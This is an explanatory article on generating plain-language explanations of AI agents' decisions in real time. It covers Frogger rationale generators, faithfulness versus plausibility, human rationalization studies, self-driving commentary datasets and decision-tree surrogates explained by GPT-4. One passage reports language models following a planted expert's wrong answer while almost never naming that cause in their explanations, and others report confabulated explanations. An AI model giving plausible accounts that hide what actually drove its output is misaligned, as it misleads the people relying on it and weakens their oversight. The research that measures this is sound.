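# Generating natural-language explanations of an AI system's decisions in real time

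## What a real-time explainer does and what it can draw on

A real-time explainer is software that explains an AI system's decisions in ordinary language while the system is still at work. The system might be a game player, a robot, a car or a language model that operates other software. The explainer is for people who work alongside the system or are responsible for what it does, many of whom have no training in machine learning. Research on these tools is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learned behaviour understandable. Much early work in the field dealt with single judgements, such as the label a program gives to a photograph. A system that acts step by step is harder to explain, because earlier choices shape later ones and a move that looks odd now may prove useful several moves later.

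### One move in Frogger

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) studies a program that comments in the first person on another program's moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river. In one example, the frog moves right, and the program generates the comment that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to move right "to avoid them". A second configuration of the commenting program gave a different reason for the same move, which was that it made the frog "more centered" and left more time to react to a car from either side.

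Both comments sound like things a player would say. What would make the comment about avoiding cars true of the program that moved the frog?

The program that moved the frog is an *agent*, a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Its *state* is its representation of the situation at one moment, here the contents of the squares around the frog. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The Frogger agent learned its policy by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that fills in a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a, of how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. To play, the agent finds the row for its current state and takes the action with the highest estimate.

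The agent makes only that comparison when it moves the frog right. The row might hold 0.7 for right, 0.4 for up and less for the other moves (the figures are invented). None of these numbers represents a car or a wish to avoid one. The cars may still have affected the choice, because their presence determines which row the agent consults and past collisions will have lowered the numbers for the moves that led to them. One can check by looking up the row for the same position with the cars removed. If up now has the largest number, the cars changed the choice and the comment is roughly correct. If right still has the largest number, perhaps because it led to the better crossing anyway, the comment mentions cars that were there but didn't affect the choice.

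The commenting program never uses this table. Its input is symbols for the squares of the board, the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. It would therefore produce the same comment for any player, human or machine, who made the same move in the same situation. The configuration that produced the remark about avoiding cars receives only a 7×7 window of squares around the frog, which is as much as the agent needs to play well. The one that produced the remark about the centre receives the whole board. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a later reflection on the project, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) describe the window as an accurate reflection of the information the agent uses, whereas the whole-board version can use information that the agent does not. A commentator limited to the window cannot base a comment on a truck that the agent could not detect, but it still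 has no information about how the agent weighed the squares that both of them receive.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ehsan and colleagues call such a comment a *rationale*, meaning a sentence that justifies an action as a person might, without necessarily reporting how the agent chose it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The comment about avoiding cars is plausible whatever the table contains, while a printout of the agent's row of numbers is faithful but explains nothing to most people. The Frogger commentator is a text generator trained on human explanations, a type that Jacovi and Goldberg single out as a case where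 plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

The gap matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the program's actual ones. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded to accept it. That position is hard to hold in full for explainers aimed at lay users, who cannot use an explanation they cannot follow. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that explanations can fairly be expected to be clear, but that people finding an explanation convincing is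 no evidence that it is faithful.

Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does not help either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could answer would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have read an explanation are better at predicting what the model will do when the input changes slightly. For instance, someone who has read the comment about cars should be able to predict what the frog does when the cars are gone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cautions that the available measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates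 the process behind a decision and so loses information, and any method will produce explanations that do not match that process on some inputs. The practical question is how faithful an explainer is for a particular agent in particular situations.

### Three meanings of "internal state"

Papers on explainers often describe them as turning an agent's "internal state" into language. That phrase can mean three different things, and a reader who confuses them will overestimate what an explainer does.

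In the Frogger work it means the agent's description of its situation, a string of symbols that records cars, logs and the frog's position. A translation of that string can be completely accurate and still not explain why the agent moved.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) treats a model's internal state as its *activations*, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. The Q-learning frog has no activations because its policy is a table. A frog controlled by a neural network would have them, and they might encode a lot about the board that never affects the next move.

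The phrase can also mean the computation that selects the action, which is usually what people want to know about when they ask why. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a pipeline x → h → y, from input to hidden representation to output. The situation is part of x, the activations are h, and the arrows represent the computation.

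Information can be present in h without influencing y. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), Eftekharizadeh warns that four properties of a piece of information do not imply one another: it is present in the network, some component seems responsible for it, disturbing it changes the output, and the network uses it. In the paper's experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a supposed expert endorsing a wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the endorsement was included. When asked to explain their choices, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

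That result shows that the explanations left out a real cause, but not whether the computation that produced them used the expert's opinion without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked inside the networks. In the strongest case, a pattern in one model's activations closely tracked the expert's choice, and altering the pattern shifted the output. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the shift. Finding a reason in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

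### Five sources of explanation text

The data and access a builder needs depend on where the explanation's text comes from. Imitating human commentary requires recordings of people explaining their own play, along with the agent's states and actions in a form that software can write out as a string of symbols. A *surrogate*, a simple and readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy, requires only a sample of the agent's states and actions; Zhang and colleagues add a short description of the environment and have a language model put the surrogate's rules into prose. Translating activations into text requires the numbers from a layer of the network, so the builder must have access to the model's internals. Asking the model to explain itself requires only the ability to question it, although training it to answer better by the method of Li and colleagues also requires measured facts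 about its workings as training data. Using reasoning written before the action requires an agent that can produce language and a way to make it write before it acts.

Deeper access to a model does not by itself make explanations more faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a language model to describe another model's activations, and they report that the descriptions sometimes contain falsehoods. For example, when the text is about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. A model's own account is weak for a different reason. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates that account through the same process as its other predictions and has no information about how it reached the earlier one. Reasoning written before the action, unlike an account written afterwards, could have influenced the decision, but the order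 alone does not show that it did.

### The analogy with human rationalization

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed an explainer that does not promise accuracy, and based their case on how people explain themselves. People do not always have conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour, and when pressed they tend to produce plausible ones on the spot. Listeners accept these as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. *Rationalization* argues that a machine that explained itself this way would be fast and easy for non-experts to follow, and could build rapport. The paper acknowledges that more accurate explanations may have to supplement such rationales in some situations.

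*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence for the premise. In one study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs hinted at an answer, as "ocean-moon" hints at Tide. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pair doubled the share of students who gave the hinted answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Hardly any of them mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked.

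Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part. These outsiders guessed largely the same causes that the participants had reported, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by applying general beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than by remembering the process. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and of a kind that people expect.

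The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the studies cannot show what people would report if interrupted mid-decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking study cannot discredit introspection of a decision process because the study concerns the causes of that process, which are not the proper object of introspection.

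*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against the sweeping version of the claim, with data from 1,144 people. Some made a hundred choices each between homes to rent or films to watch, then reported how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy did clearly worse than the people who had made them. These were simple choices between options with listed attributes, with no hidden influence like the one in the stocking study, so both sets of findings can be true.

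The analogy supports the modest claim that a rationale may be useful even when it is not a report, since people benefit from exchanging plausible reasons without inspecting the causes of their behaviour. It does not show that a rationale is true of the agent, and the comparison fails in two places. First, on Nisbett and Wilson's account, a person's explanation is right when common beliefs about human behaviour happen to fit the case. The Frogger commentator applies beliefs about human players to an agent that is not human, and Ehsan and colleagues themselves noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, does not learn to play Frogger as people do. Second, a commentator that receives only states and actions is in the position of the paid observers in the work of Morris and colleagues, who saw the choices but still knew less than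 the people who made them.

### What "real time" demands

An explanation is real-time if it arrives while the person can still act on it. The time available depends on the task. Ehsan and colleagues say that an operator who learns why a robot failed might try again, give the learning algorithm more training, or report a fault to the manufacturer. The fault report can wait a few hours, but someone deciding whether to send the robot back into a damaged building needs the explanation immediately.

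Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their Frogger commentator gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in return for an immediate response. Zhang and colleagues build their surrogate once, in advance, but must query a language model for each new explanation. Reasoning written before the action gives a person the earliest warning but delays the action until the writing is done. The Frogger commentator needs the chosen action as part of its input, so it can comment only after the decision. Unless the system delays the frog's move until someone has read the comment, the earliest move a person can prevent is the next one.

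## Training an explainer on recorded human commentary

The program that commented on the frog's moves learned from people who had played the same game and explained their moves aloud. Ehsan and colleagues treat the task as translation. A program that translates French into English can learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Similarly, their program learns from pairs that match a move and the board situation with what a person said about that move. Their two systems, built in 2017 and 2019, use a type of neural network that is no longer widely used, but the approach is easiest to follow in them, and researchers who work on driving still face the same problems with data.

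### Recording the players

For the 2017 system, 12 people on three continents played *Frogger* while thinking aloud. They uploaded videos of their games to a transcription service and matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. That is a small number for training a neural network, and free speech provides no correct answers against which to score the network's output. Ehsan and colleagues therefore used the remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces sentences like the players' for particular combinations of board and move.

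Each rule applies to a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the board before the move, a is the move and s₂ is the board after it. The researchers ran the grammar over every possible triple on a map, set aside a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing, and duplicated the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples. They then replaced 30 percent of the map rows with a dummy value to keep the network from memorizing whole boards.

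Including s₂ gives the commentator the board after the move, which the agent did not have when it chose. A comment could therefore present an outcome as a reason for the move, for example by citing a log that drifted into reach while the frog was moving.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, an earlier description of the 2019 system, that writing such a grammar takes a lot of work. The newer system has no grammar. Sixty people played a version of *Frogger* that stopped for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone. The player explained the move, software transcribed the explanation immediately, and the player could correct the text. Test players had often repeated a move for the same reason, so the researchers added a button that reused the previous explanation. After the game, players stepped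 through a replay of all their moves and could edit the explanations again. The task took each player about 36 minutes on average, and together they explained more than 2,000 moves.

Nobody cleaned the text before training, and this seems to have led to errors in the commentator's output. In one generated rationale the frog plans to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", and another mentions "laws" that have to line up before the frog can jump. Presumably the speech recognizer transcribed "log" as "law", the players did not notice, and the network learned the mistake.

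The *Frogger* players explained each move after making it, and this timing affects what people say. For *EgoTL* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues recorded 50 volunteers doing household tasks and had them announce each step before taking it. In the paper's example, a person who speaks in advance says that a chair is blocking the direct route, so the chair has to move first. A description given afterwards typically mentions only moving the chair and walking on, and leaves out the change of plan. The *Frogger* players spoke within seconds, but they already knew whether the move had worked. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also give reason to doubt that even prompt explanations always name the real cause. Some of the players' explanations in the training data may therefore be rationalizations.

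### Turning a board into a sentence

The string of symbols for the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the lives left is always 261 symbols long in the version that Ehsan and colleagues describe in most detail. Those symbols come from a vocabulary of 491, and the output sentences use a vocabulary of 1,104 words. For a frog that moves right because of cars to its left and in front of it, a shortened and simplified input might be:

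`empty car empty / car frog empty / column 6, row 3 / right / 3 lives`

An encoder-decoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together, turns this line into words. Both networks are recurrent, meaning that they process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, or vector, from each step to the next. The encoder computes hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the symbol at position t. The vector for a car therefore also carries information about the symbols before it. The decoder produces the sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the input X and the words so far, so the probability of a whole sentence is

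p(y₁, …, yₘ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X).

Training adjusts both networks so that the sentences in the training data become more probable.

Early encoder-decoders squeezed the whole input into one vector of fixed length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. Their remedy was *attention*, which lets the decoder search the input again for each word it produces. *Does Neural Machine Translation Benefit from Larger Context?* (2017) sets out the arithmetic. Before the decoder produces word i, a small network gives every input position t a score, based on the previous word, the decoder's own vector and hₜ. After rescaling, the scores become weights αₜ,ᵢ that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

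sᵢ = Σₜ αₜ,ᵢ hₜ.

Both *Frogger* systems take their attention mechanism from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), which describes a global form that covers every input position and a local form that covers only some.

Suppose the decoder has produced "I had" and needs the next word. This simplified example has three input positions, with invented scores of 2 for the car on the left, 2 for the car in front and 0 for the empty square on the right. The usual way to rescale the scores is to raise e to the power of each one and divide by the total, which gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The weighted sum then consists almost entirely of the vectors for the two cars, and a trained decoder would give the word "cars" a high probability. The network adds that word to the sentence and calculates new scores. When it reaches the phrase about needing to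 move right, most of the weight may be on the symbol for the move. The network continues until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

These are the commentator's weights, so a weight of 0.47 on a car suggests that the car's symbol contributed to the choice of a word, but does not indicate whether the car contributed to the frog's move.

### Scoring the 2017 system

Two good comments on the same move may share few words, which makes automatic scoring difficult. So for each sentence the network generated, Ehsan and colleagues searched for the most similar sentence the grammar could produce. They measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. The network's sentence counted as correct if the rule that produced the similar sentence was also the rule behind the test example. When several rules tied for the highest similarity, only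 one had to match.

The table shows accuracy on three maps with different densities of cars on the road and logs in the river. For comparison, it also includes results for a program that always uses the most common rule on the map and one that picks a sentence at random.

| Map | Encoder-decoder | Commonest rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% filled | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% filled | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
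| 75% filled | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network learned which kind of comment suits which situation, including situations absent from its training examples. However, the researchers discarded any generated sentence whose similarity to the grammar's sentences was below 0.7, so that garbled output would not match a rule by accident. They do not report how many they discarded. If the accuracy figures exclude those sentences, the success rate would have been lower for a user who received all of the network's output.

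The source of the reference answers matters more than the threshold. The same grammar produced the training and test sentences, so accuracy here measures how well the system reproduces rules that researchers wrote from the remarks of 12 people. A system could score 1.0 and still give the wrong reason for every move the agent made. The 2019 system had no grammar and therefore no comparable reference answers, so Ehsan and colleagues relied on people's ratings.

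### A window or the whole board

Ehsan and colleagues call the version of the commentator that receives the 7×7 window *focused-view* and the version that receives the whole board *complete-view*. In the complete-view version, each square has a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a dummy value.

The masking guards against learning from coincidences, which are more common on a larger board. If players happened to mention danger several times while a log sat in a distant corner, a network could learn to associate the two. Because any square may be masked, a single square is a less dependable cue, and the network is more likely to learn to use all parts of the board.

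The complete-view comments take in more of the board than the focused-view ones. When the frog moves left, the focused-view comment says that it is getting ready to jump onto the next log. The complete-view comment says that logs further up will not arrive in time, and adds what the frog will do if its own log drifts too far. When the frog moves back down the board, the focused-view comment says only that it had to avoid falling off, while the complete-view comment explains that a log in the middle was not going to arrive.

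People preferred the complete-view comments, although these can mention things outside the agent's window. A builder who follows that preference removes the design's only safeguard against comments about things the agent did not observe.

The safeguard is weak in any case. The comment that the agent moved left "so I can jump onto the next log" describes a plan to jump, which a Q-learning agent doesn't have. Its estimates include later rewards, so the log may well be why the estimate for moving left is high. But the explainer would give the same comment if the estimate were high for another reason.

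### The same comment for every agent

The 2019 commentator never uses the agent's table, so it is a function g(s, a) of only the state and the action. In a hypothetical example, three agents control frogs in the same position. The first agent's table has 0.70 for right and 0.40 for up. The second has 0.70 and 0.69, so it barely prefers right. The third has a fault that makes it always go right. All three frogs move right, and the commentator gives the same explanation each time, that there were cars to avoid. An operator who relied on the comments would have no warning of the fault until the third frog ran into something.

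The 2019 user studies show that the method depends little on the agent. Ehsan and colleagues took the moves from human players and fed them to the commentator, which produced rationales in the usual way.

Even a person's reason for acting often can't be determined from the situation and the action. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, point out that someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistaken belief. They recorded players' speech because the actions alone could not show which. A commentator trained on such recordings has no speech to resolve this ambiguity when it explains a new move, so it will tend to give whatever explanation was common among players in similar positions.

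Because the method is independent of the agent, the agent's owner can retrain or replace the agent without collecting new commentary. Ehsan and colleagues also defend the method for its speed and accessibility, not its accuracy. In an earlier description of the 2019 system, they wrote that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process", but in the 2019 paper they wrote that rationales do not *necessarily* reveal it. The earlier wording is more accurate, since the commentator has no access to that process.

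The strength of this defence depends on the use. Ehsan and colleagues proposed the method for computer-controlled companions in video games, where a player mainly wants a teammate whose behaviour makes sense. The defence is less persuasive for the search-and-rescue robot in the 2017 paper's introduction, because an operator who asks why the robot failed needs the cause. Speed only partly explains why the action values are left out, since the agent has already looked them up to choose its move and passing them to the commentator would take almost no time. The training data is the harder problem, because people explaining their own play do not discuss the numbers in an agent's table.

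### Linking commentary to a driving network

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with cars in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They note that nobody can obtain a human explanation of what a vehicle's controller was "thinking", so they instead created BDD-X, a collection of dashboard-camera videos with written explanations. Paid annotators watched footage of human driving, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the car did and, separately, why. The collection covers 6,984 videos, about 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 annotated actions. Since the annotators were not the drivers, their explanations are guesses even about the human drivers' reasons.

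To connect this text to a machine's decisions, Kim and colleagues made use of attention inside the controller. Their controller is a neural network that takes camera images and predicts acceleration and change of course. It gives each region of the image a weight and works from the weighted sum, just as the *Frogger* decoder does with symbols. Kim and colleagues then compared three text generators, all of which receive the controller's predictions:

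- The *rationalization* generator computes its own attention weights with no link to the controller's.
- The *strongly aligned* generator works directly from the image information that the controller has already weighted.
- The *weakly aligned* generator computes its own weights but pays a penalty during training when they diverge from the controller's.

The penalty is

Lₐ = λₐ Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜₜ,ᵢ (log αᶜₜ,ᵢ − log αʲₜ,ᵢ),

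where αᶜ and αʲ are the weights of the controller and the text generator for region i at time t, and λₐ sets how much the penalty counts. It is zero when the two sets of weights are identical, and it becomes large when the generator neglects a region that the controller weighted heavily. In one example the controller gave weight to a vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators said that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalization generator gave the vehicle no weight and said that the car was turning right.

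Human judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. A majority accepted 66.0 percent of those from the weakly aligned generator, 64.0 percent from the rationalization generator and 62.4 percent from the strongly aligned one. Weak alignment and rationalization differ by five stretches of video. The judges rated whether an explanation was correct for the scene, so the ratings measure plausibility and do not test faithfulness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily weighted region may not affect the controller's output at all unless a further step filters out the regions that have no causal effect. Still, alignment links the text to the controller's workings in a way the *Frogger* commentator does not, so two controllers that brake at the same moment for different reasons could receive different explanations.

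### Newer models and newer recordings

Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in nearly all work of this kind. They rely on attention throughout and process every position of their input in parallel. A builder today would normally start with a model already trained on a very large amount of text and images, then train it further on a modest set of recordings. *EgoTL* did this with the speech of 50 volunteers in 400 recordings of household tasks, and the extra training improved the models' own planning and step-by-step reasoning. The *Frogger* recordings were instead used to teach one program to comment on another.

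Researchers once had to transcribe and label think-aloud recordings by hand, which kept studies small. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* and analysed recordings of 640 people thinking aloud as they solved arithmetic puzzles. Liu, Warrier and colleagues matched speech to 136,876 actions by 64 players of unfamiliar games, but their aim is to study human learning, and they do not train an explainer on the data.

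Drivers are harder to record than players because traffic can't be paused. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded commentary from 35 experienced drivers and instructors in Brisbane. Drivers could comment whenever they liked, and a researcher in the front seat asked about a manoeuvre only after it was over and if it was safe to talk. An engineer in the back flagged the remaining events for an interview after the drive, in which the driver watched a 15-second replay of each one. Of the 2,050 events in the dataset, 861 were flagged in this way. Explanations given in the car were shorter than those given afterwards, with a median of 13 words against 19, but were about as likely to mention what might happen next (69 percent against 70 percent).

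Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues also tested how well transformers could generate such explanations. The highest BLEU score was 0.036, compared with 0.010 for picking a recorded explanation at random. These very low scores are a poor guide to what current systems could achieve, because the models were small and several years old, and they received labels for the action and type of situation and data on the car's motion, but no video. BLEU also penalizes valid explanations that use different words from the driver's.

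Most driving datasets with language still do not record the driver's own commentary. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how people phrase driving explanations, uses 16,392 explanations from BDD-X, which average 13.8 words and come from onlookers. In other collections, software writes the text. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the commentary used to train the driving model SimLingo comes from templates that a program fills in with facts from a simulator. Templates can supply any amount of text that is correct about the simulated road, but they include only the reasons that whoever wrote them thought of. The self-driving company Wayve, by contrast, trained LINGO-1, a model it announced in 2023, on commentary its own expert drivers gave as they drove.

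Recorded commentary can also guide the design of an explainer that is not trained to imitate it. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, analysed three hours of driving by an instructor in London who spoke his thoughts aloud. He usually said what he had observed, then what he planned to do, and made general remarks after the manoeuvre. Sometimes he added what would have happened had he acted differently, for example that going around a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle. Omeiza and colleagues adopted this style for their explanations, but the reasons come from a decision tree rather than a network trained on his words. The tree predicts the car's action through a series of explicit tests, and each explanation cites the tests that contributed most to the prediction.

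## Writing explanations from a simplified copy of the agent's policy

The London driving commentary took its reasons from a decision tree. A tree can also stand in for an agent whose policy is unreadable, such as a neural network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) revise a method they first published in 2023. They train a tree to imitate the agent, find the tests in the tree that lead to the agent's current action, and have a language model write an explanation from those tests. Unlike the *Frogger* comments, the explanation depends on how the particular agent behaves.

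### Copying the agent into a tree

The tree π̂ is the solution to an imitation problem:

π̂ = argmin over π ∈ Π of E[L(s\*, a\*, π)], where s\* and a\* come from π\*.

Here π\* is the agent's policy, Π is the set of trees to choose from, and L is the penalty for a tree π that disagrees with the agent's action a\* in state s\*. E is the average over states, so π̂ is the tree with the lowest average penalty.

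The choice of states in that average matters. A tree trained only on the agent's own games will eventually make a wrong move, which may lead to a state the agent never visits. The tree has no training examples for such states, so it is likely to go wrong again. Zhang and colleagues therefore use DAgger, an algorithm that lets the tree act, collects the states it reaches, adds the agent's choices in those states to the training data, and retrains the tree. The builder must be able to run the agent in new states, so a recording of its past behaviour is not enough, but the builder never has to look inside the agent.

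Training happens once per agent, but two further steps run for every explanation. First, software follows the tree from its root to the action for the current state sₜ, which gives the *decision path*, dp = Path(π̂, sₜ). Then it turns each test on the path into a short sentence and inserts these sentences and the action into a prompt for the language model. The rest of the prompt is fixed and contains a description of the environment, a note on what the path means, and three example explanations by a human expert. Following a path takes almost no time, so nearly all the delay comes from the language model.

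The fixed text in the prompt has to correct the language model's default assumptions. For example, it specifies that larger y-coordinates are further south in the main test environment, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treated them as further north. It also specifies that rubble does not block movement and that the agent may not be acting optimally.

### One move, two strategies

That environment is a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents can follow one of three strategies. Under *Search* they explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone. Under *Rescue* they clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them. Under *Fixed* they ignore both and move in a set pattern.

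Suppose the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. If there are unexplored rooms and rubble in that direction, the move fits both Search and Rescue, and only the next move will show which strategy the engineer is following. Someone who knows only the situation and the move can't tell. The decision paths are different, however. In a much shortened version with invented details, they might be:

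`Search: (0, 0) explored / (1, 0) explored / (2, 0) not explored / go east`

`Rescue: (0, 1) has no rubble / (2, 1) has rubble / go east`

The Search path contains no test for rubble. If rubble had affected the engineer's choices in situations like this one, the tree would probably have needed such a test to copy them. The language model can therefore infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble.

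Real paths are longer and less tidy. One of the examples in the prompt has 32 lines, and 29 of them are negative, such as that the engineer is not in room (3, 2). The expert's explanation is that the engineer is moving east because room (2, 2) contains rubble, and that it seems to be looking for rubble to clear. The explanation leaves out the rubble in room (3, 4), which is also listed in the path. So even a perfect path does not determine the explanation. The writer has to select a few tests and infer from "the tree tested for rubble" that "the engineer is looking for rubble". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causes, and describe this step as inferring *possible* intent.

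### How often the explanations were right

Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' policies by hand so that they would know the real strategies when scoring the explanations. GPT-4 produced the explanations and a human expert judged them, with 20 moves in each condition. In the two comparison conditions, GPT-4 received either a sample of the agent's states and actions or only the current state and action, instead of the path. The table shows how often the explanation named the right strategy. The Search and Rescue rows cover only ambiguous moves like the engineer's.

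| Agent's strategy | With decision path | With sampled behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's actions as what a sensible person would do in a disaster, which is to clear rubble and rescue victims straight away. Rescue agents do behave this way, so the 60 and 70 percent in that row don't show that GPT-4 had inferred their strategy. Its explanations almost always failed for Search and Fixed agents, which don't behave this way. People's accounts of their own choices followed the same pattern in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The path helped because it provided evidence against GPT-4's default explanation.

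The size of the gap is partly due to the set-up. GPT-4 received the path as plain sentences, but in the other two conditions it received rows of ones and zeros, because states written out in words would have taken up too much of the prompt. Some of the failures with sampled behaviour may come from this format. Current models accept far longer prompts, so a builder could now supply hundreds of moves in words. The policies were also hand-written, and a program that follows explicit rules is probably easier to copy into a tree than a neural network is.

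The explanations were much less reliable about the agent's exact destination. For Search agents, explanations based on the path named the right room in 35 percent of ambiguous cases and in 25 percent of cases where the destination was more than one move away. A path can show that the agent is looking for unexplored rooms without showing which one it is heading for. When the agent was about to reach its goal, explanations based on the path were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those written without it.

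Confabulation was less common with the path. According to the 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues, the rate across the seven combinations of strategy and type of move ranged from 0 to 15 percent with the path and from 12 to 60 percent with neither path nor samples. Sampled behaviour could raise the rate. For Fixed agents, it was 57 percent when GPT-4 had samples, 30 percent when it had only the current state, and 5 percent when it had the path. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with little information makes more cautious statements, which are less often false but also less informative.

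GPT-4 then predicted each agent's next action from the explanation it had just written. For Search agents, predictions based on the path were right in 80 to 95 percent of cases. For Rescue agents, they were right in 80 percent of cases where the goal was further off and 85 percent of ambiguous cases, but only 40 percent of cases where the current action completed the goal. In that last group, predictions based on sampled behaviour were right 75 percent of the time, and those based on the current state alone were right 65 percent of the time.

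The figure is low because a decision path contains only the tests that led to the current action. If the engineer is clearing rubble in this room, the path may contain nothing about the other rooms, and so nothing about where the engineer will go next. An explainer that uses only the path can account for what the agent is doing now, but an operator who wants to know what comes next needs more information. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the prompt.

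A correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation behind it is correct. For Fixed agents, GPT-4 predicted 65 percent of next actions correctly when given sampled behaviour, compared with 40 percent when given the path, but with sampled behaviour it never gave the right reason. It identified that the agent moved north and south, but not that the agent was ignoring victims and rubble.

### Templates instead of a language model

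Earlier systems produced their text from templates, as did the program that wrote SimLingo's training commentary. A template for a policy might begin "I go east when …", and software adds a ready-made phrase for each condition that applies. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that describes a robot's policy and answers general and specific questions from the people who work with it. The system handles several kinds of controller, including hand-written rules, learned tables like the *Frogger* agent's, and neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. It is partly meant to help non-experts diagnose faults.

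Zhang and colleagues included a template version of the decision path in their studies. It contained no confabulations, since a template cannot invent a victim that is not in the data. But filling a template with the engineer's path produces dozens of sentences about rooms, and the reader still has to work out the strategy. The language model reduces them to a few sentences and names the strategy, but it can introduce false statements in doing so. People clearly preferred the language model's version. The template's text may be the better record for an engineer checking a log after an accident, but a teammate in the middle of a rescue has no time to read it.

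### Questioning a simulator

A tree shows which conditions go together with an action, but not what the agent would have done if one of them had been different. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) get this information in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* by rerunning the agent's own policy in a simulator. In their system, AXIS, a language model chooses the experiments. They tested it on simulated traffic.

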